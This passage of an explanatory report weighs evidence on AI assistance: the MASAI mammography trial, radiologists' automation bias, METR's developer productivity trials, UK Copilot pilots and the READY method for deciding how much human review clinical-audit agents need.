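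Floyd (2026), in *The Average Is Nobody's Result*, cautions that the researchers chose the dividing lines for the reanalysis after seeing the results, and that the striking loss is based on only six readers. Those six were selected because they scored well without the program, so some had probably had a lucky session and would have tended to score lower in any other. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was small, because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught. The study is good evidence that an average can hide harm, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm such programs do.

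### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) directly tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and were shown ratings presented as coming from an AI system. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports the share of mammograms they rated correctly.

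| Suggested rating | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. As in the physicians' trial in Pakistan, part of this gap in accuracy comes from losing good advice.

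Experience gave readers some protection here, whereas in the British study the strongest readers' performance dropped the most, possibly because experts can question a wrong rating but have nothing to question when a mark is missing.

### One reader or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 declined to take part. After staff took the images, a computer randomly assigned each participant to AI-supported or standard reading.

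In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In practice, 7.2% scored 10. Radiologists were instructed to recall women for further tests if their examinations were in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

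For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks, so that they wouldn't simply adopt them. But they could see the risk score from the start, and the researchers intended it to influence them. Cancer is rare in exams with low scores and much more common in those with high scores, so knowing the score should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second.

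In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read, so differences in reader skill are unlikely to explain the results, though they might in Shi's study of online raters. MASAI's control group also provided a concurrent baseline, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked.

### More cancers from fewer readings

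| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). With AI, they recalled 83 more women, of whom 76 had cancer and 7 did not.

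The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scores were in the extra-high range, overriding the program's strongest warning for about 400 women. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to overrule the program with keeping false positives low. Whether the radiologists were right to do so depends on how many of those women later developed cancer.

The 44.2% saving is in the number of readings, and a reading with AI could take longer than one without. If each reading took 20% longer, the saving in time would be 33%, and at 79% longer there would be no saving. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the system's coverage, the share of cases it handled without human review, was zero.

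### Waiting for the missed cancers

Finding more cancers does not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. Nobody performs biopsies on women with clear mammograms, just as Amsterdam did not systematically investigate the applicants its model passed over, so screening programmes count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They tend to be aggressive, and they are the main outcome planned for the MASAI trial.

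Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Those rates correspond to 82 and 93 cancers. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, follows from the counts:

- AI-supported: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
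- Standard: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some grow quickly after the mammogram and others are hidden by dense tissue. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland who had developed interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%). If the share was similar in Sweden, perfect human reading would have prevented only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group. The interval cancer count also excludes missed cancers that grow slowly enough to be found at the next screening.

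### A margin of 20%

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20%, so the trial would pass if the ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the control group's had a 95% confidence interval that ended below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed.

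It passed narrowly. By the usual approximation for a ratio of two counts, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have raised the upper confidence limit to 1.21. The AI group would still have had fewer interval cancers than the control group, but the trial could not have ruled out a rate more than 20% higher.

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm would be acceptable in return for other benefits. Here it is 20% of the control rate, or about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. A programme short of radiologists might accept that risk, while one with enough might want a stricter limit. A stricter limit would also have required a larger trial.

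Passing does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Much of the coverage nonetheless treated the 12% reduction as established. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes the trial as the first to show that AI improves the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. However, Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* that the researchers acknowledged the study was not large enough to show superiority.

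### Results by age, density and cancer type

Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. The overall false-positive rate was almost identical with and without AI, but this average concealed differences by age. The rate was higher with AI among women aged 60 and over, so it was probably slightly lower with AI among younger women.

Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so women with dense breasts have the most to gain. Among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without it. This result is promising but probably imprecise. If a tenth of the cancers in each group occurred in such breasts, the comparison would involve about 42 cancers with AI and 36 without, and an 11-point gap could easily be due to chance.

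For invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, the counts give a sensitivity of 78% with AI and 71% without. For in-situ cancers, which have not spread, Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports a sensitivity of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. That comparison depends on only 7 and 4 interval cancers, too few to judge whether AI helps.

The numbers are also small for individual types of invasive cancer:

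| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lobular cancers found at screening | 31 | 40 |
| Triple-negative cancers found at screening | 16 | 6 |
| Triple-negative interval cancers | 12 | 16 |
| Luminal B interval cancers | 23 | 30 |
| All interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and they are the only common type that radiologists found less often with AI than without it. The ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23), so this could be a real weakness or chance. The last row, which combines several subtypes, has a ratio of 0.73, with an interval of roughly 0.49 to 1.08 that also includes 1. Among the 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk, radiologists found no cancers in either group.

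The trial could not compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity. Up to 35% of the population it served had an immigrant background, so many women with such a background probably took part, but it is unknown whether the system worked equally well for them.

### Found early or found unnecessarily

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than radiologists without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance could explain part of this difference of 65, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 120.

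Some of the remaining difference presumably comes from detecting cancers early that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosis exposes women to treatment they don't need and raises sensitivity, because each harmless cancer detected counts as a true positive. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 76.9% (273 of 355).

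The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Low-grade in-situ cancers of the milk ducts are the least likely of the in-situ grades to progress, and each group had three. The AI group had 12 more high-grade cases and 9 more intermediate ones. It also had 58 more invasive tumours of up to 2 cm and 46 more invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes this pattern as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

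That conclusion is premature. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. Detecting these early may help some women but not others. As Sánchez notes, none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for mortality, but the trial did not clearly show that AI lowered that rate.

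The next screening round should help show whether AI found cancers early or found mostly harmless ones. Fewer cancers should be found in the AI group in that round if AI caught them early, while the groups should have similar numbers if most were harmless. Lång's team plans to study that round, including the number of advanced cancers. It is also re-examining the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original mammograms.

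### One country, one system, sixteen radiologists

The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden. Radiologists there recall few women; the recall rate in the control group was 1.9%. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite, the rate was 6.2% before AI and 6.6% with it. A program that adds few false alarms among radiologists who rarely recall women might add more elsewhere.

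American radiologists interviewed in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval* (Hall, 2026) raised the more basic problem that one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, so there is no second reading to save. In response to the concern that the study took place in only one country, Wendie Berg said researchers had widely tested the same software in other populations and on other equipment. Such tests support the software's accuracy, but they don't show how radiologists elsewhere will respond to it.

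*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* provides evidence from Germany that is closer to routine use. It compared 260,739 women screened with AI and 201,079 screened without it, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The study was not randomised, so differences between the groups or their readers may have affected the results. The European position paper reports detection gains of 17% and 18% in two non-randomised studies, compared with 29% in MASAI.

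The way a programme uses AI may matter as much as the software. Hernström and colleagues cite studies in Sweden and Hungary where AI had a different role and detection rose by only 4% to 5%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes tests of AI alongside two radiologists. A third reader can catch cancers both radiologists missed, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings they do.

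Software also changes faster than a trial can finish. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. The upgrade therefore improved recognition only of cancers that radiologists already found, not of those they had missed.

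All but two of MASAI's radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and 11 of the 16 read over 5,000 examinations a year. Less experienced readers might gain more from AI because they have more to learn from it, or gain less because they are quicker to accept its mistakes. Trials in colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot adenomas (growths that can become cancer), have had conflicting results. Floyd describes a trial in Galicia in which AI raised detection among weaker doctors from 45.5% to 52.1% and made no clear difference among stronger ones. In a trial in Hong Kong and mainland China, experts gained more than non-experts.

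When the MASAI trial's cancer detection results came out in 2025, other randomised trials with different reading arrangements were starting or being planned. Lång's team scheduled a trial in Ethiopia for March 2026, using AI with bedside ultrasound in places that have no radiologists. It will test AI in conditions very different from Sweden's, but it can't show whether the Swedish reading arrangement works elsewhere.

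### Losing skill with assistance

Even if AI helps radiologists now, they may become worse at reading mammograms without it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward, a relative drop of about a fifth. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing, because it rests on a before-and-after comparison, and patients or workload may also have changed.

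MASAI was not designed to test whether radiologists lose skill when they use AI, but its results leave that possibility open. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting those women from the final totals leaves about 26,000 screened later, with detection rates of roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the program better. The radiologists may also have become worse at reading without it, which would have made AI look better by lowering the baseline. However, chance could easily produce a fall from 5.1 to 4.5, so the figures don't show that this happened.

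Lång's team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists handled low-risk and high-risk examinations with and without its help. Comparing early and late readings in the control group would give some indication of whether radiologists' unaided skill declined. A screening programme that adopts AI could keep checking for this by randomly assigning a few sessions to standard double reading, as MASAI's radiologists did by rolling a die. The programme would lose some of the 44% reduction in reading workload, but it would have a current baseline and radiologists who still practise reading without AI.

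## Time saved in software and office pilots, reported and measured

Sweden's screening trial counted radiologists' readings but did not time them. Office pilots often report minutes saved, but these figures are usually estimates by the people who used the software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared such estimates with measured times. The 16 software developers in the study believed that AI had reduced the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%.

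### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited developers who help run large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

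The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the task | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

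log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise, and the proportional change in time is *e*^β − 1. A β of 0.174 gives the 19% increase.

The "measured" times came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. Self-reporting made little difference to the result, since the slowdown on tasks with usable screen recordings was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers knew how long their tasks had taken, but misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Office surveys require the same judgment when they ask staff to estimate how much time AI saved them.

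### What the screen recordings showed

The researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were idle somewhat more often.

Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting took 4%. On the 119-minute task, that would be about 11 minutes and 5 minutes, which is less than the 19-minute slowdown. Prompting, idle time and slower work elsewhere must account for the rest, as well as offsetting the time AI saved on coding.

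The 9% probably understates the time lost to poor output, because some of that time would look like ordinary testing or debugging to someone watching a recording. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it alone.

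The developers may not have noticed that AI slowed them down because they mistook easier work for faster work. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. An employer might well value easier work but shouldn't record it as time saved. The developers knew their own code unusually well, and AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they had most experience with. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or to later models.

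### When developers won't work without AI

METR's second trial estimated a speed-up rather than a slowdown. It started in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the improvement since early 2025.

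The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, and that all ten would take equally long without it. The average saving is 25%. If developers keep the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

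This assumes that developers can tell where AI will help. Although the first trial gives reason to doubt their judgement, their forecasts in it had some value. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. The tasks missing from the second trial were therefore probably ones with larger savings.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task took.

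METR has since tried a different design in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, and researchers randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. But without a no-AI baseline, the 1.8 only compares the two models and doesn't measure how much time using AI saves. The design would suit an organisation that has already decided to buy an AI tool and is choosing between two products.

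### Minutes a day in UK government offices

British civil servants have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial with 20,000 staff in late 2024 and reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

That figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. Staff chose a range for their daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts averaged the midpoints and counted the top range as 60 minutes. The survey had no comparison group, and nearly two-thirds of licence holders did not respond. If non-respondents had saved nothing, the average across all licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That is unlikely, but enthusiasts may well have been more willing to reply.

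The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by also surveying 2,535 staff who did not have Copilot. It adjusted for job, grade, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. When the department asked users how much time Copilot saved them, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Averaging those answers in the same way as the Government Digital Service gives about 37 minutes. The two questions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but adding a comparison group seems to have roughly halved the estimated saving. The 19-minute estimate still relies on self-reports. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial.

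A third evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), also looked at the quality of the work. For a week, 300 staff kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts counted the time spent as a loss if the person didn't use the output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

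After this correction, the average saving on drafting documents fell slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. For data analysis it fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and for generating images a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of half an hour. The correction is strict because it treats new tasks as worthless, but without it the averages would include time "saved" on unnecessary work.

The department then timed six people with Copilot and five without it on set tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5.

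| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. Still, the Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which staff believed Copilot saved them time on data analysis. The slides show why time alone is a poor measure. Copilot users finished 7 minutes 43 seconds sooner, but their slides needed correcting, and the saving would have disappeared if the corrections took that long.

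The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. This finding is weak because productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it. Some staff said they used the time for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk.

### A formula for net time saved

A pilot can put the costs and savings of a task into one formula:

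Net time saved = time without AI − (prompting + waiting + reviewing + correcting) − (chance that an error slips through × time lost to it)

Waiting counts only if the person can't do other work meanwhile, and correcting includes any part of the task the person finishes by hand.

Suppose a briefing takes an official 60 minutes to write without AI. With AI, the official gets a complete draft after six minutes of prompting and waiting, then needs 20 minutes to review it and 19 to correct it. One briefing in 20 still contains an error that takes colleagues five hours to sort out. In a second version, the software links each claim to its source, which halves the reviewing time and reduces missed errors to one briefing in 50.

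| Minutes per briefing | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 60 | 60 |
| Prompting and waiting | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewing | 20 | 10 |
| Correcting | 19 | 19 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | 0.02 × 300 = 6 |
| **Net time saved** | **0** | **19** |

Without links, the official would truthfully report finishing 15 minutes early, but the organisation would gain nothing. The AI writes equally fast with or without links, so the whole difference comes from how easily the official can check the draft.

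The example assumes that officials working alone make no serious errors. If 3% of their own briefings contained an equally serious error, only the extra 2% should be attributed to the AI, and the version without links would save 9 minutes. A pilot therefore needs to measure errors in unaided work too. The last term is the hardest to estimate, because people may not discover the errors until after the pilot ends.

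### Checking that falls on somebody else

The formula gives the wrong answer if the pilot counts only the AI user's time. METR's first trial included the time developers spent on a task before and after a colleague reviewed it, but not the colleague's own time. After review, developers spent another 15 minutes on tasks done with AI and another 9 minutes on tasks done without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the office pilots, nobody timed the people who received the emails and slides, but the Department for Business and Trade interviewed six staff without Copilot, who had noticed no productivity gains among colleagues who had it.

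Evidence from software companies suggests that this hidden time can be large. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of coding, tasks and meetings at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The research review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster.

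AI can save an organisation time but lose it money, because the reviewer is often the more senior person. If AI saves a junior employee 30 minutes at $40 an hour but adds 15 minutes of review for a senior one at $100 an hour, the organisation gains 15 minutes and loses $5. If several juniors depend on one reviewer, their drafts arrive faster but wait in a queue, and that delay can cost even more.

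### The verification-value paradox in legal work

Lawyers can rarely skip checking AI output. US courts have punished some for citing cases that AI invented, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because skipping the check would hurt them more than doing it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association and several states telling lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients.

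The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj describes a "verification-value paradox", in which AI speeds up a lawyer's work but the checking it requires can cancel the saving. The argument is strongest where checking means redoing the work, as when a lawyer has to repeat a search to confirm that a summary of the case law omits nothing important. It applies less to confirming that a cited case exists, which takes a minute or two even if finding the case would have taken an hour.

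The evidence is mixed. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI helped law students draft documents faster, and a later one in which 85% of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research. But law students who reviewed default judgments in Los Angeles still saved time, even with checking, using an AI assistant that linked its recommendations to passages in the court files.

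One reply to the paradox is that not every output needs full checking. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and lowers the chance of a missed error from 10% to 1%. The check saves time on average if a missed error would waste more than about 3.7 hours (20 minutes ÷ 0.09). An invented citation in a court filing easily wastes that much time, while an awkward sentence in an internal note does not. The reply holds for such notes, but lawyers must be able to tell beforehand which outputs could do serious harm. Hours are also a poor measure of some harms, such as losing a client's case.

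### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Low | People guess how long work would take without AI |
| Diary | Moderate | The same guess, though about a recent task |
| Software logs | Low once set up | Logs leave out work done without AI |
| Screen recordings | High | People may work differently when recorded |
| Timed random assignment | Highest | People avoid the arm without AI |

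Even a careful survey's results depend heavily on its wording. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their teams, depending on the question. One explanation is that people use AI to build things that would have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as an interactive dashboard. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied.

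Using logs avoids the need to survey people, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate this for 5,305 coding sessions by seven staff. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across the staff, and METR treats these figures as soft upper limits. Someone who codes four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other half in meetings does 20 hours' work in 8, so they are 2.5 times as fast overall. The gain in value may be far smaller. In a calculation that METR (2026) discusses, AI cuts the time for the tasks it assists by 80%, but total output rises by only about 17%, and METR thinks even that is probably too high.

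Timing work under random assignment replaces guesses about time saved with measurements, but it is expensive. At $150 an hour, pay for the roughly 490 hours of work in METR's first trial came to about $74,000, excluding the cost of labelling recordings.

An organisation could run a similar trial more cheaply, because its staff are already at work and people report the length of their tasks accurately. Staff would write down each task before starting it, toss a coin to decide whether they may use AI, and record how long the task took. Reviewers would record their time too, and someone who didn't know which tasks involved AI would mark a sample for quality. The Department for Business and Trade's diaries supplied times for 1,411 tasks, nearly six times as many as METR's first trial. Other things being equal, randomising that many tasks would give a confidence interval less than half as wide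 as METR's, but office tasks vary so much that the real improvement would be smaller. Some staff would hold back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, as METR's developers did. Asking staff to list those tasks too would show how much work the comparison leaves out.

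## Clinical-audit agents: how much human review a reliability target requires

The office pilots measured how long checking takes. An organisation can also set a reliability target and work out how much human checking an AI system needs to meet it. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a method Scale AI published in September 2026, does this for AI agents. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 16 systems that audit patient records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

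Scale AI sells healthcare AI agents with continuous evaluation, so it gains if customers decide that benchmark scores are not enough. Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026) reports that Droege has made reliability the company's main message because customers avoid products that usually work well but sometimes make huge mistakes. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate the method, and the paper reports a result that went against the researchers' expectations. But its conclusions depend on the unmeasured assumption that human reviewers get 90% of cases right.

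### Auditing 750 patient records

The audits come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies 25 questions to 30 patients each, using anonymised records from one academic medical centre. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to work out the patient's normal level of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, then check whether creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times that level. It answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage. "Lack of data" counts as correct if the record doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

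AI models produced most of the answer key. Three models with access to the full marking criteria voted on each case, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three disagreed. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 systems tested, which may have helped their scores. The benchmark deliberately includes many unclear cases, so a hospital with a different mix would need a different amount of review.

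### The reliability formula

READY judges the agent and its reviewers together:

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Reliability, *R*, is the share of all cases that end with the right answer. Coverage, *c*, is the share of cases in which the organisation accepts the agent's answer without review. The share of accepted cases that end with the right answer is *a*, and the same share for reviewed cases is *h*.

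Suppose an organisation accepts 70% of an agent's answers, and 80% of those are right. If reviewers get 90% of the other cases right, reliability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. If they get only 60% right, it is 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74. The agent would therefore meet a target of 0.76 only with the better reviewers.

The average cost of a case is

*C* = *k*ₘ + *k*ₕ × (1 − *c*)

where *k*ₘ is the cost of running the agent and *k*ₕ is the cost of a review. If a run costs $1 and a review costs $20, coverage of 70% gives an average of $7. The organisation pays for the run even when a person reviews the case, because the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to accept its answer. READY looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets the target, which under this formula is the one with the highest coverage.

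With *h* at 90%, having people review every case would be more reliable than any of the arrangements that left some audits to an agent. The practical question is therefore how much reliability an organisation would give up to reduce human review. An agent whose accepted answers were right 95% of the time would raise reliability above the reviewers' level. The company's announcement, *Introducing READY* (Xue, Chatrath and Zhu), says that reliability is capped at the human reviewer's accuracy, but that was true in this study only because no system's accepted answers were right more than 90% of the time.

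### Ranking answers by confidence

READY sends an audit to a person when the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold. This helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

A risk–coverage curve shows how well confidence figures separate correct answers from wrong ones. An evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate among the accepted answers against coverage, the share of answers accepted. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work published in 2010. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

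| System | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, most confident half | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.5% | 16.3% | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.1% | 25.5% | 0.261 |

Sonnet 5's AURC is 0.203. If its confidence carried no information about which answers were right, its curve would be flat and its AURC would equal its overall error rate, 0.275. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would lower the AURC to about 0.04. Sonnet 5's confidence achieves less than a third of that possible reduction.

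AURC mixes ranking quality with accuracy, since a system that makes few errors gets a low AURC even if it ranks them badly. Subtracting the best possible area doesn't fully separate the two, according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Ties in confidence also add noise, because *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that some software ranks tied answers arbitrarily. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its top confidence to more than half of its answers, so its "most confident half" is not well defined.

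Chatrath and colleagues also report AUROC, which measures only the ranking. It ranged from 0.563 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.711 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, one of the least accurate systems. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12. Xue and colleagues conclude that accuracy and knowing when to escalate are different skills. But with only 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.58 to 0.40, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

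### Choosing a threshold and testing it on new cases

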